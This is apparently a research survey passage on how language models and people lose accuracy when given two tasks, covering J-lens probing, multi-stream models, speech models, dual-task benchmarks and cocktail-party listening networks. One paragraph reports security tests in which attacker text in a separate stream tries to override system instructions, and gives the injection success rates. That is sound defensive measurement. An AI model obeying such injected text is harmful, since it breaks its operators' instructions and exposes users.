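Copying a sentence probably leaves room for another task because it makes little use of the representations that the J-lens picks out, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. When they suppressed the ten strongest J-lens words at every position across a band of layers, the model still predicted most next tokens in ordinary text much as before. But the strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step.

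One such question asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across a larger set of these questions, such swaps changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the matching one 70% of the time. So the model does use these representations when its answer depends on them. In the copying test, the model's output doesn't depend on "seven", so finding "seven" shows that the model computed the number but doesn't show that the model could have used it.

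People show a similar difference between practised and demanding activities. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) relate it to the global workspace theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, but only a little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where any of them can use it. Dehaene and Naccache think this limit explains the psychological refractory period and why people miss things while attending to something else. They argue that if the J-space had a similar limit, two concepts held at once should interfere with each other.

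Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model two silent tasks while it copied the sentence. It concentrated either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept while working out 3² − 2. At each copied token where one task appeared in the J-lens's top ten, they checked whether the other did too. As a control, they took the second task's appearances from a different prompt that gave the model only that task.

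| Silent tasks | Chance of finding both at a token | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts appeared together about as often as the control predicted, so they hardly interfered with each other. The concept and the computed answer, however, seldom appeared at the same token. In one example, the concept was present at "ook" and the answer at "on". The model avoided the interference, without removing it, by dividing the sentence between the two tasks, much as a driver might talk only on straight stretches of road.

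Even with this schedule, the J-lens found the sum's answer less often when the model also had to hold a concept. When the sum was the only silent task, its answer reached the top five of the J-lens ranking somewhere in the sentence on 95% of trials. With the concept added, this fell to 72%, a dual-task cost of 24% by the formula from the start of this report. The model never had to state the answer, so this figure measures a loss in what the J-lens could find.

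Dehaene and Naccache say this suggests that the system has limited capacity, but that it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of people. Two concepts can coexist almost freely, which does not fit their original prediction. Estimates of how much the J-space can hold also depend on the counting method. About 25 J-lens words are typically active at once, but many of them may describe the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six of those words were present at any moment across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. Part of the model's capacity therefore comes from storing different things at different depths, which is another way to keep them apart.

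### Models with more than one output

A chat model cannot play rock, paper, scissors fairly, because one player has to write first. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, use this example to argue for training models on several parallel streams of text. One stream might hold the user's words, another the model's reply and a third its reasoning. Each forward pass produces one token for every output stream, and the probability of all the streams together is:

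P(all streams) = Π P(token t of stream h | all tokens before t, in every stream)

The product runs over every stream and every step. At step t, the model can use anything written in any stream at earlier steps, but not what another stream is writing at that step. So neither player in the game can see the other's choice before making its own.

Each stream's token also has its own position in the network, and therefore its own running list of numbers. The streams use the same weights, but one can influence another only through attention. Unlike the colour and word signals in the small networks, the streams don't compete for a single output. This is much like running a separate copy of the model for each task, except that information can pass between the streams.

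Tokens in one stream could still draw attention weight away from another, so Su and colleagues count positions separately in each stream and add a learned marker that identifies the stream.

They trained small models to solve a problem while still reading it, and compared them with models trained on a single stream. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Accuracy, one stream | Accuracy, parallel streams | Reduction in delay |
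|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.4% | 88.9% | 28% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 60.8% | 64.0% | 42% |
| LogicNLI (logical inference) | 62.0% | 63.6% | 19% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 75.1% | 74.7% | 43% |

Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, and the answers came sooner. A model that checked its solution in a separate stream while writing it scored 65.6% on LogicNLI, compared with 65.2% for a single-stream model that checked its work afterwards and took much longer.

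In all these tests the streams worked on one shared problem, where a solver benefits from what the reader has just read. The tests do not show whether a model could translate a letter in one stream while solving an unrelated equation in another. Su and colleagues also used small models and little training data, and they expect less benefit on tasks that must be done in order, such as writing proofs.

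Their security tests come closer to measuring unwanted influence between streams. They put a system's instructions in one stream and an attacker's text in another, then measured how often the attack made the model break those instructions. On one benchmark of attacks hidden in other material, the success rate for Qwen3-4B fell from 81% with a single stream to 42% with separate ones, so separating the streams did not always stop one from overriding another.

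### Listening, speaking and reasoning together

A full-duplex speech model, which can listen and speak at the same time, has to process incoming sound while producing its own, and it cannot control when that sound arrives. At each step, Moshi, a speech model from 2024, adds together the representations of the user's speech, its own speech and some accompanying text to form one list of numbers. Its streams therefore share a list from the start, whereas Su and colleagues give each stream its own.

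*RUBATO* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead has the streams take turns in one sequence of tokens. It divides time into short frames, for example of 80 milliseconds. In each frame, the model processes one token each for the user's audio, its own audio, the user's text and its own text. It then uses the rest of the frame to produce as many reasoning tokens as the hardware allows. The model switches between listening, speaking and thinking so quickly that it seems to the user to do all three at once.

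Taking turns creates its own kind of interference. A transformer infers the order and timing of tokens from the distance between them, so the number of reasoning tokens in each frame distorts the apparent timing of the user's audio. With three reasoning tokens in a frame, consecutive pieces of audio are seven positions apart. With ten, they are 14 apart, even though the same 80 milliseconds have passed.

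Shih and colleagues solve this by giving the model two clocks. One advances only on audio and text tokens, and the other only on reasoning tokens, so successive pieces of the user's audio are always four positions apart. They trained the model at the slowest and fastest reasoning speeds and tested it at speeds in between. On spoken school mathematics problems, their best version scored between 48.7% and 51.1% at every speed, while a baseline model fell to 1.7% at the intermediate speeds.

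In another test, a user interjected while the model was speaking and reasoning. The model with two clocks scored between 40.0% and 45.1%, and the baseline failed completely. The lower scores suggest that overlap still hurts performance. Measuring this as a dual-task cost would require comparing scores on the same questions with and without the interruption.

Separate clocks remove the timing distortion, but the tasks still take turns, and the time in each frame limits how much reasoning the model can do. Some developers instead pair a fast model that handles the conversation with a slower one that reasons in the background. Shih and colleagues object that the fast model still has to schedule two streams, the live audio and its messages to the other model.

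## How much accuracy do language models lose when a second task is added?

A language model given two tasks in one message usually does each slightly worse than when it is given that task alone. Most published losses in accuracy are a few percentage points, but some are zero and one is more than 60 points. The large losses tend to have other possible causes, such as a longer prompt, an ambiguous instruction or a limit on reply length.

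### A small task on the side

The benchmark in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* adds a short extra task to a reasoning problem. Each prompt lists several problems of the same kind, and the model has to answer only the one that the prompt repeats at the end. There are three kinds of problem:

- In word problems, someone gives away and loses some tarts, and the model works out how many are left.
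- In chains, one substance turns into another over several steps, and the model names the substance that started the chain.
- In analogies, the model works out a rule, such as putting an exclamation mark in front of a code, and applies it to a new code.

The extra task is to remember the words TIGER, RED and JULY and write them at the end, to count how often "the" appears, or to multiply 34 by 26 without showing any working. Five open models attempted 200 problems of each kind, with these average accuracies:

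| Problem | No extra task | Memory | Counting | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Counting "the" lowered accuracy on word problems by 6.1 points, a dual-task cost of 7%. The memory task lowered accuracy on analogies by a similar 6.5 points, but the dual-task cost was 14% because the models got fewer than half of the analogies right without a second task.

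The memory task lowered accuracy on word problems by 1 to 6 points in four of the five models, but Llama3.1-8B rose from 58.5% to 73%, so the average across all five barely changed. Without Llama, the average loss on word problems is 3.4 points for the memory task, 6.8 for counting and 6.9 for multiplication. It is unclear why Llama improved. It was much worse than the others at these problems, and changing a prompt's wording can shift a weak model's accuracy regardless of what the new words ask for.

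The memory task is also much easier for a model than for a person, because the three words stay in the model's context and it only needs to copy them, while a person has to remember them. The benchmark scores only the main problem, so a model that skipped the extra task would appear to do both with no loss of accuracy.

If tasks interfere because they share representations, adding multiplication should reduce accuracy on word problems more than adding word counting does, since word problems also need arithmetic. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both cases. This is a weak test because counting also involves numbers, and the model could leave the multiplication until the end of its reply.

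Larger models also lose accuracy when the extra task is substantial. In a second experiment, models answered a question about one legal contract or scientific paper while also answering questions about others in the same prompt. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 59.7 to 54.6 on contracts and from 42.3 to 29.0 on papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71.3 to 63.1 on contracts and from 29.9 to 22.0 on papers. When the extra task was to summarise the other documents, both models lost only 2 to 3 points.

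### Losses in both directions

Mittal (2026) scored both tasks in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*. One was a short piece of writing with a formatting rule that a program could check, such as using only capital letters or ending with a set phrase. The other was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, an article to summarise, or one or more school mathematics problems. Mittal compares following the rule to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home.

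| | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replies that kept the rule** | | | |
| Writing only | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Writing and one maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Writing and five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| **Accuracy on the maths** | | | |
| One problem, no rule | 93.3% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| One problem and a rule | 85.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
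| Three problems and a rule | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Five problems and a rule | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% on one problem without a rule to 27% on three in a row with one. Mittal did not test three in a row without a rule, so the rule may not account for the whole fall. Some decline is likely because three problems give more chances to make a mistake. But if o4-mini got each problem right 93% of the time, it would get all three right about 80% of the time, so the extra chances can explain only a small part of the fall.

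Mittal also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and for o4-mini that limit includes the reasoning it does before replying. Long chains of problems may have used up the limit, but o4-mini did better on five problems (54%) than on three. The growing mental load that Mittal suggests wouldn't explain that either. Scoring may also have played a part, since the program took the last number in a reply as the answer, and some formatting rules could put a different number there. The figures for single problems are more reliable, and there the rule lowered accuracy by 7 points for o4-mini, 3 for DeepSeek and 11 for Llama.

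Some of the broken formatting rules look more like misunderstandings than lapses. Mittal read 187 replies in which a model got the second task right but broke a rule it had followed without that task. Mittal classified 169 of them as cases where the model followed the rule in one part of the reply but not in the rest. In one case, the prompt asked for a rap song ending with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which broke the rule. Another prompt asked for exactly three names as bullet points and then gave a maths problem. o4-mini listed three names but also used a list to set out its working, so the checking program counted seven items. A person could easily read either instruction as applying only to the first task.

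In a clearer failure, a prompt asked DeepSeek to put its entire response in quotation marks, but DeepSeek put them around the speech it had written and not around the trivia answer that followed.

Rules about the end of a reply suffered most. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek followed the rule about a closing phrase 50 percentage points less often, but it still followed rules against commas or certain words almost perfectly. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban on commas at every token, whereas it must produce the closing phrase long after the instruction. But a model that answers two tasks in order will always put more text after the closing phrase, so the failure doesn't show whether the model lost track of the rule or misread it.

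A reminder to follow the formatting rules raised compliance to at least 90% with every kind of second task. But the prompts with the reminder also dropped the original writing task and kept only its rule, so the gain may come partly from the models having less to do. With a trivia question as the second task, replies averaged 248 tokens with the reminder and 558 without it.

Models also break more rules when given more of them, even without a second task. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes work by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include in their replies. The strongest models did well up to a point and then declined sharply. In Mittal's own test, o4-mini always followed a single rule, but given five rules and no maths, it followed all of them only 55% of the time. Adding three maths problems lowered that to 32.5%. Requiring every rule to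 hold makes small failure rates look large, because a model that follows each of five rules 89% of the time will follow all five only 56% of the time if its failures are independent.

### Extra text or extra work?

A second task makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load*, adding nine irrelevant word problems to the prompt lowered the models' accuracy by 1.5 points, and adding 49 lowered it by 14. GPT-5's score on contracts fell by 27.6 points when 49 unrelated passages were added to the one it needed. But length cannot explain the effect of the small side tasks, which were only a sentence or two long. Asking a model to count the word "the" lowered its accuracy on word problems about four times as much as adding nine extra problems did.

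The loss also depends on what the extra text contains. Added examples lowered accuracy far more on analogies than on word problems, because each example suggested another possible rule. Nine irrelevant sets of examples cut accuracy on analogies from 75.5% to 41.9%, a much larger drop than any of the side tasks caused.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models could reliably count how often one word appeared in a passage but did considerably worse when they had to count several words at once in the same passage.

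Dai and Fan compared the effects of extra text and extra work. They showed each model a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked for the exact number. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it counts correctly more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

For the dual-task test, the model got another task first and then the row of items, and it replied with two numbers, one for each task. The controls also required two numbers, so the format of the reply could not explain a difference between them and the real tasks. The real tasks were to apply a rule to a row of symbols, to apply a rule to a grid, or to follow a pointer chain, in which each entry gives the location of the next. Dai and Fan measured capacity five times for each combination:

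| Task alongside counting | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 items | 357 items |
| Control: grid with its answer printed | 0.93 of solo | 0.91 of solo |
| Control: reading question | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Rule on a row | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Rule on a grid | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Pointer chain | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Only two of the six real combinations lowered capacity noticeably more than the controls. The clearer case was the pointer chain, which cut Sonnet's capacity to between 62 and 64 items in all five runs. The gap between the chain and the matched-length control was far too large to be due to chance. Dai and Fan had included the chain as a control because a model can write down its place in the chain as it goes.

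Gemini's capacity under the grid rule is much weaker evidence because it was not distinguishable from its capacity with the matched-length control. It did differ from its capacity when counting alone (p = 0.03), but across six combinations, at least one p-value that low would occur about 17% of the time even if no task had any effect.

The results for Sonnet do not fit well with a single limit shared by all tasks. Sonnet lost a third of its counting capacity when it also had to answer pointer chains, though it answered every chain correctly. The grid rule was much harder for it, and it often got the grids wrong, but its counting fell no more than with the controls. Sonnet may have kept up its counting by doing worse on the grids, but that would not explain why the easy task reduced counting more than the difficult one.

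Sonnet's count also collapsed at around 63 items in one run with the reading control. The pointer chain may therefore trigger a failure that sometimes happens without it, instead of using up part of a capacity. Dai and Fan do not claim to have found a shared resource, and they say other kinds of interference could produce the same result.

In some smaller models, extra text alone had effects as large as any of these. When Dai and Fan repeated the experiment on three open models, the two controls cut the capacity of Qwen3.6-35B to 0.56 and 0.52 of its solo level. Without those controls, a second task would have appeared to halve the model's ability to count. The open models got at most 7% of the real rule tasks right, so they could not be used to test the effect of those tasks.

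### Can models escape by doing the tasks in turn?

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, lose accuracy when a second task is added because they reason less about each task. This happens even though they could finish one task before starting the next, which would remove any interference from doing both at once.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several in one prompt. They measured accuracy on the questions asked alone again in separate runs, so that lucky answers in the first three attempts would not inflate the baseline. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points of accuracy. Smaller open models lost more, but simple factual questions, which need little reasoning, showed no such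 loss.

Li and colleagues then counted the tokens that each model spent thinking about each question. For k questions in a prompt, the amount roughly followed a power law:

thinking per question ≈ thinking when alone × k^−0.54

The exponent is the median over models and sets of questions, and it varied from −0.88 to −0.04. With the median value, the rule gives:

| Questions in the prompt | Thinking per question, compared with alone | Total thinking, compared with one question |
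|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 times |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times |

Models cut their thinking by about the same share on long and short questions, but they were much more likely to get the long ones wrong. For example, when asked each question separately, a model might spend 4,000 tokens on an easy question that needs only 800, and 8,000 on a hard question that needs 6,000. In a prompt with ten questions, it would spend about 1,150 tokens on the easy question and still get it right, but the 2,300 it would spend on the hard one would be far too few.

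The models probably make these errors because they think too little. When Li and colleagues cut a model's thinking short on single questions, accuracy again fell most on the questions that took longest, and the losses were generally larger. The models did not think less for lack of space, since most replies used less than a quarter of the available context. *REST* (2025), which gave 34 reasoning models several problems at once, also found that raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made a negligible difference.

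These models had no deadline, unlike a student who has to divide an hour between ten exam questions. Li and colleagues think the models have learned how much to think about one question and do not adjust properly when there are several. That is still interference, because one task makes another go worse, but the tasks need not compete for the same units.

Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that putting several questions in one prompt reduced reasoning while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' account if the models had been reasoning more than the questions required. *ConPress* (2026) defines the compression rate as the percentage by which reasoning per question falls when questions share a prompt instead of being asked alone. The median power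 law implies a rate of 31% for two questions and 71% for ten.

Li and colleagues also found that each model tended to fail on the same questions whatever the size of the group, though these questions differed between models. Putting each model's vulnerable questions in small groups and the rest in large ones cut token use by 43% on average across their tests, without lowering accuracy.

Claude Opus 5 was less affected than the smaller models. When given six randomly chosen science questions at once, including ones it could not reliably answer, its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.7% and it used 18% fewer tokens per question. Qwen3 4B Thinking's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.4%, and it used 68% fewer tokens per question. The stronger model seems to lose less accuracy because it shortens its thinking less, though Li and colleagues tested only one model of that class.

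Thinking for longer also helps only with some tasks. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens but left the median counting capacity unchanged. In a smaller test on 13 models, reasoning increased the number of swaps over which a model could track objects by a median factor of 4.6. A model tracking swaps can write down where each object is after each swap and continue from there. When a model counts a row of identical items, a note of "40 so far" does not help much, because nothing in the row marks the fortieth item.

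Very few dual-task results cover recent models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all lose some accuracy when a second task is added. Dai and Fan tested Sonnet and Gemini, but the Opus figures come from a quite different test by Li and colleagues, so its loss cannot be compared with the other two. Dai and Fan also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, but it did so badly on the extra tasks alone that the versions they gave it were too small to count as a load.

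### The same sentences for people and models

Emura and Sugawara inserted arithmetic problems into sentences to test whether a second task changes how readers interpret a sentence, as well as how often they get it wrong. People under strain tend to rely on what usually happens, so they may read "The cocktail blended the bartender" as if the bartender had blended the cocktail. If so, solving arithmetic problems should impair their understanding of implausible sentences more than of plausible ones.

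They recruited 33 people online and kept 14 after applying the same screening as for the models, which removed those who did poorly on the sentences alone or on the sums. The proportion of questions these people answered correctly was:

| | Sentence alone | Sums to ignore | Sums to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Odd sentences | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Gap (before rounding) | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.064 |

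When people also had to solve sums, their accuracy fell by 13 points on ordinary sentences and 17 on odd ones. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence more than doubled, but most of the loss was common to both. The shift towards guessing what is plausible added about 4 points to the loss on odd sentences, in a sample of only 14 people.

For the models, Emura and Sugawara tested whether the gap was larger with sums to solve than with sums to ignore:

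extra gap = (ordinary − odd, solving) − (ordinary − odd, ignoring)

Like people, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed a larger accuracy gap between ordinary and odd sentences when they had to solve the sums. GPT-4o did worse on odd sentences in four of the six grammatical constructions tested. The two reasoning models did too, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%, so the effect was small. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 had trouble with odd sentences as soon as sums appeared among the words, and solving the sums made no clear difference. People lost accuracy both from the extra text and from solving the sums.

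The first three models were most likely to misread sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which makes sense if the small words are ignored ("chef sent friend gift"). So these models seem to have relied more on the main words and their usual relationship, much as people under load are thought to do. The errors were most common when the sums had 30-digit numbers, which people did not have to attempt.

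However, people and models did the two tasks differently. People saw the sentence one word at a time and typed the answer to each sum as it came up, so they had to calculate while remembering an unfinished sentence. The models received the whole sentence at once, with instructions to write out all the sums before answering the question and to give the sums priority. They could therefore do the tasks mostly one after the other, with the sentence still in their context.

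Solving the sums also required a longer reply than ignoring them, so the models that did worse may have been affected by what they had just written. Emura and Sugawara could check this by having the models copy out printed answers to the sums before answering the question. Emura and Sugawara also discarded every trial with a wrong sum. This ensured that participants were attempting both tasks, but it removed the trials in which someone had neglected the sums to concentrate on the sentence.

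Emura and Sugawara describe their work as a first step towards a direct comparison. The models' task would be closer to the human one if they received one word at a time and had to answer each sum as it arrived. Even then, the earlier words would remain in a model's context, while a person would have to remember them.

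## Does a network trained to follow one voice fail where people fail?

People and networks can be compared more closely on listening than on Emura and Sugawara's sentences, because a researcher can give both the same recording and ask for the same word. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, did this with recordings of people talking over one another. The task requires selective rather than divided attention.

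### The cocktail party problem

In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) asked how people understand one person while others are speaking, and on what principles one could build a machine to do the same. He called this the cocktail party problem. In his first experiments, he recorded one speaker reading two passages and mixed them on a single tape, so that listeners could not use voice or direction to tell the passages apart. They had to repeat one passage aloud and could replay the tape as often as they liked. They found this very difficult and played some phrases 10 to 20 times, but they separated the passages almost completely.

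Listeners' mistakes were mostly plausible phrases, which suggests they were predicting what was likely to come next. Cherry then made up two speeches entirely from newspaper clichés, such as "the man in the street". A listener who caught a word or two could fill in the whole cliché, but one cliché gave no clue to the next. Listeners now picked up phrases from both speeches about equally and could not separate them.

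The task became easy when Cherry played a different message into each ear. Listeners repeated the message in the right ear without trouble, though in a monotone and sometimes with little idea of what it was about. He then asked what they had noticed in the left ear:

| Sound in the ignored ear | What listeners noticed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English speech | That it was speech, but not a single word |
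| A woman's voice in place of a man's | The change of voice, nearly always |
| English that changed to German | No change; they assumed it was English |
| Speech played backwards | A few found it odd, others thought it normal |
| A steady tone | The tone, always |

Some of these gaps could be failures of memory, since Cherry asked his questions afterwards and people remember less of what they hear while attending to something else. In another experiment, he played the same passage into both ears with a long delay between them, and gradually shortened the delay. Nearly all listeners eventually noticed that the messages were the same, mostly when the delay was between two and six seconds. This suggests that people sometimes recognise words in the ear they are ignoring, since the listeners could not have noticed the match otherwise.

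### Early or late selection

Donald Broadbent used a filter to explain why people miss much of what they hear in the ignored ear. According to *Defining the Role of Attention in Hierarchical Auditory Processing*, he thought the brain processes all sounds in parallel up to the filter, which lets some through based on physical features such as frequency and loudness. In his theory, the brain does not work out the meaning of the rest. Psychologists call this early selection. It fits most of Cherry's table, because a change in pitch is physical and a change to German mostly is not, but it does not fit the experiment with the delayed passage.

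Deutsch and Deutsch proposed late selection, in which the brain processes everything for meaning and selects afterwards. Anne Treisman took a position in between with her attenuation theory, in which the filter weakens the ignored message without blocking it. *Modeling the Effects of Perceptual Load* explains that important or expected words have a lower threshold in this theory, so people can notice them even when the signal is weak.

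The best-known test uses the listener's own name. *The cocktail-party problem revisited* (Bronkhorst, 2015) reviews a replication by Wood and Cowan in which about a third of listeners remembered hearing their name in the ignored ear. In the seconds after the name, those listeners also made more mistakes or fell behind in repeating the message in the other ear, while those who missed it did not. The rate was higher in *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem*, where 42 of 81 people noticed their name.

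The disruption after the name shows that attention moved to the ignored ear. Bronkhorst infers that the brain must process some meaning before attention arrives, because otherwise nothing would trigger the move. But he points out that the early experimenters had little control over where people's attention was, so some listeners may have been sampling the other ear. Brain recordings are less open to this objection. Pulvermüller and colleagues played speech with grammatical errors into one ear while people listened for odd tones in the other. In the first 150 milliseconds, the brain responded to the errors in the same way whether or not people had to do the tone task.

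Many psychologists now accept that the stage at which attention selects information can vary. Perceptual load theory attributes this variation to a limited resource. If the main task uses up a person's resources, none are left to process distractors. If the task is easy, the spare resources go to the distractors. *Conceptual and methodological concerns in the theory of perceptual load* objects that this is really an early-selection theory, since in both cases people process only what receives resources. Either way, the theory explains attention errors by limited resources. Griffith and colleagues tested whether a network could make similar errors without such a shortage.

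### How the network picks out a voice

Each trial began with a cue, two seconds of the target voice by itself. In the two-second mixture that followed, the same voice said something else while other people talked or other sounds played. The network had to choose, from 800 words, the one the target voice was saying in the middle of the mixture. The cue identified the voice and its location but gave no information about the word.

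The drone network built by Ravi and colleagues used a task signal to open and close gates on its hidden units. Here the sound of the cue controls similar gates, which Griffith and colleagues call feature gains. The network works as follows:

1. A fixed simulation of the inner ear splits the sound at each ear into 40 frequency bands.
2. The cue passes through a convolutional network, which stores the average activity of every feature at every stage.
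3. A sigmoid (S-shaped) function turns each average into a gain.
4. The mixture passes through the same network with the same weights, and at each stage the network multiplies every feature by its gain.
5. Before the next stage, a normalisation step rescales the activity, so that what counts is how strong a feature is relative to the others.
6. The last layer gives a probability to each of the 800 words.

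The function for the gain is:

gain = a + (1 − a) / (1 + e^(−b(m − c)))

Here m is the feature's average activity during the cue, a is the lowest possible gain, b sets how steeply the gain rises and c is the threshold around which it rises. Training sets a, b and c for each stage, along with the network's ordinary weights.

Griffith illustrates the idea with pitch in MIT News' *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”*. If the cue is a low voice, units that represent low pitch get a large gain and units for high pitch get a small one. Suppose that a is 0.1, b is 4 and c is 2, and that a high voice and a low voice are equally loud in the mixture:

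| Feature | Average activity in the cue | Gain | Activity in the mixture | Activity after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 3 | 0.98 | 5 | 4.9 |
| High pitch | 1 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.6 |

The two features began equal, but the low one is now more than eight times as strong. Suppose instead that both voices are low and each contributes 5 to the low-pitch feature. The gain of 0.98 applies to the total of 10, so the distractor passes through as strongly as the target. A stronger gain would not help, because it would strengthen both voices. The network can separate them only by another feature, such as location.

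Neuroscientists had already found that neurons tuned to an attended feature respond more strongly, as if their activity had been multiplied, but they did not know whether this was enough to let a listener follow one voice. Griffith and colleagues trained ten versions of the network, each with a different design, on nearly four million mixtures in simulated rooms with echoes. Each mixture had one to six distractors. In half of the mixtures, all the distractors were in the same place as the target, so a network that relied only on location would often fail. Training rewarded only the correct word, so any resemblance to people's errors had to come from the task and the design.

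### Errors in the same places

In the main experiment, 195 people heard the same kinds of cues and mixtures over headphones, with the same sound in both ears. They typed the middle word, and the program accepted only the 800 words the network could choose. The target ranged from 9 decibels quieter than the competing sound to 3 decibels louder. At the quietest level, the competing sound had about eight times the power of the target.

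The networks came close to people's overall accuracy and lost accuracy in similar conditions. Both did worse as the competing sound got louder, and speech disrupted them more than noise did. Both did better when the competing talker was of the opposite sex to the target or spoke Mandarin. The participants were native English speakers, and the networks had trained only on English speech.

People rarely reported a word that the wrong person had said, but they did so more often when the target speaker was quieter and when both speakers were of the same sex. The networks made these errors in the same conditions and nearly as often. People's slightly higher rate may be due to lapses in concentration, which the networks do not have.

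Whispering removes pitch, one of the features that distinguish voices. In an experiment with 90 people, whispered words were about as easy to understand as normally voiced ones when there was one speaker, but much harder when another person whispered at the same time. The networks showed the same pattern.

Griffith and colleagues also simulated published experiments on the location of sounds. When distractors moved away from the target to both sides, the networks benefited about as much as people had. The networks also benefited from an illusion of separation that helps people. If a distractor plays from the right and again from the front 4 milliseconds later, people hear it only on the right, probably because the brain treats the later copy as an echo. This makes a target voice in front easier to follow, even though one copy of the distractor still comes from the front.

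### Predictions that people confirmed

These results match what researchers already knew about people. Predicting something new is a harder test. Griffith and colleagues ran the networks on every combination of target and distractor locations, far more than they could have tested on people, and two patterns stood out.

The networks benefited much more from horizontal than from vertical separation between the voices. Earlier studies of vertical separation had given mixed results, and the researchers knew of none that had compared the two directions in the same setting. They seated 33 people in front of an array of loudspeakers and found the same difference. This makes sense because sounds to the left or right reach the two ears differently, whereas listeners judge height mostly from cues at each ear separately.

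The networks also needed only a small separation when the target was straight ahead, but a much larger one when it was off to the side. An experiment with 28 people confirmed this pattern.

However, people did somewhat better than the networks in both experiments. They started at about the same level as the networks and improved as they went on, perhaps because they got used to the room. The networks could not improve during the experiments because their weights stayed fixed after training.

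### Where selection happens in the network

Griffith and colleagues also looked for the stage at which the network separates the voices. At each stage, they compared the activity for the mixture with the activity for the target alone and for the distractor alone. If the network has selected the target, the activity for the mixture should resemble the activity for the target more. In the early stages it resembled both about equally, and it clearly resembled the target more only in the later stages. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern. Studies of the human auditory cortex have likewise found that attention strengthens the response to the target voice mainly at later stages.

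The network applies gains at every stage, starting with the simulated ear, so its design did not force selection to happen late. Units in the early stages responded to location and the speaker's identity, and sensitivity to words became strong only in later stages. The researchers suggest that selection may appear late in the brain because that is where it helps, though the network's structure could also have influenced the result.

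"Late" has a narrower sense here than in the dispute between Broadbent and Deutsch and Deutsch over whether people process the meaning of an ignored message. A network that only labels words cannot settle that dispute. When its lowest gain is above zero, the network resembles Treisman's account, because the ignored voice gets through in weakened form. But the gains depend only on the cue, so the network has no equivalent of the low threshold that lets people notice their own name.

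To find out whether the gains were responsible for the likeness to people, Griffith and colleagues trained four alternatives. They compared each one's scores with people's across 200 experimental conditions:

| Alternative network | Increase in typical error against people's scores | Drop in the share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| No gains; cue and mixture enter together | 7 points | 9 points |
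| Gains after normalisation instead of before | 8 points | 8 points |
| Gains only at the simulated ear | 4 points | 4 points |
| Gains only at the last convolutional stage | 12.5 points | 51 points |

Both columns show the difference from the standard networks, in percentage points. Every alternative resembled people less and benefited less from spatial separation. Size cannot explain this, because the networks with gains at a single stage had only 21 fewer weights than the standard one, out of 62.6 million, and the network without gains was slightly larger.

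The test does not show that gains are necessary. Griffith and colleagues think a large enough network without them would probably do as well with enough training, perhaps by learning something equivalent. They also built each alternative on only one design, while the standard network's results are averaged over ten designs. Transformer attention is a different mechanism, and they note that nothing directs it at a particular sound source.

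### Errors without a scarce resource

A network uses all its weights on every trial and does not tire or become distracted, yet it still sometimes reports the wrong person's word. So a listener can make such errors without running out of a resource. If two voices share the features a listener uses to pick out one of them, strengthening those features strengthens both voices. This resembles the interference over shared colour units in the small networks of Musslick and colleagues.

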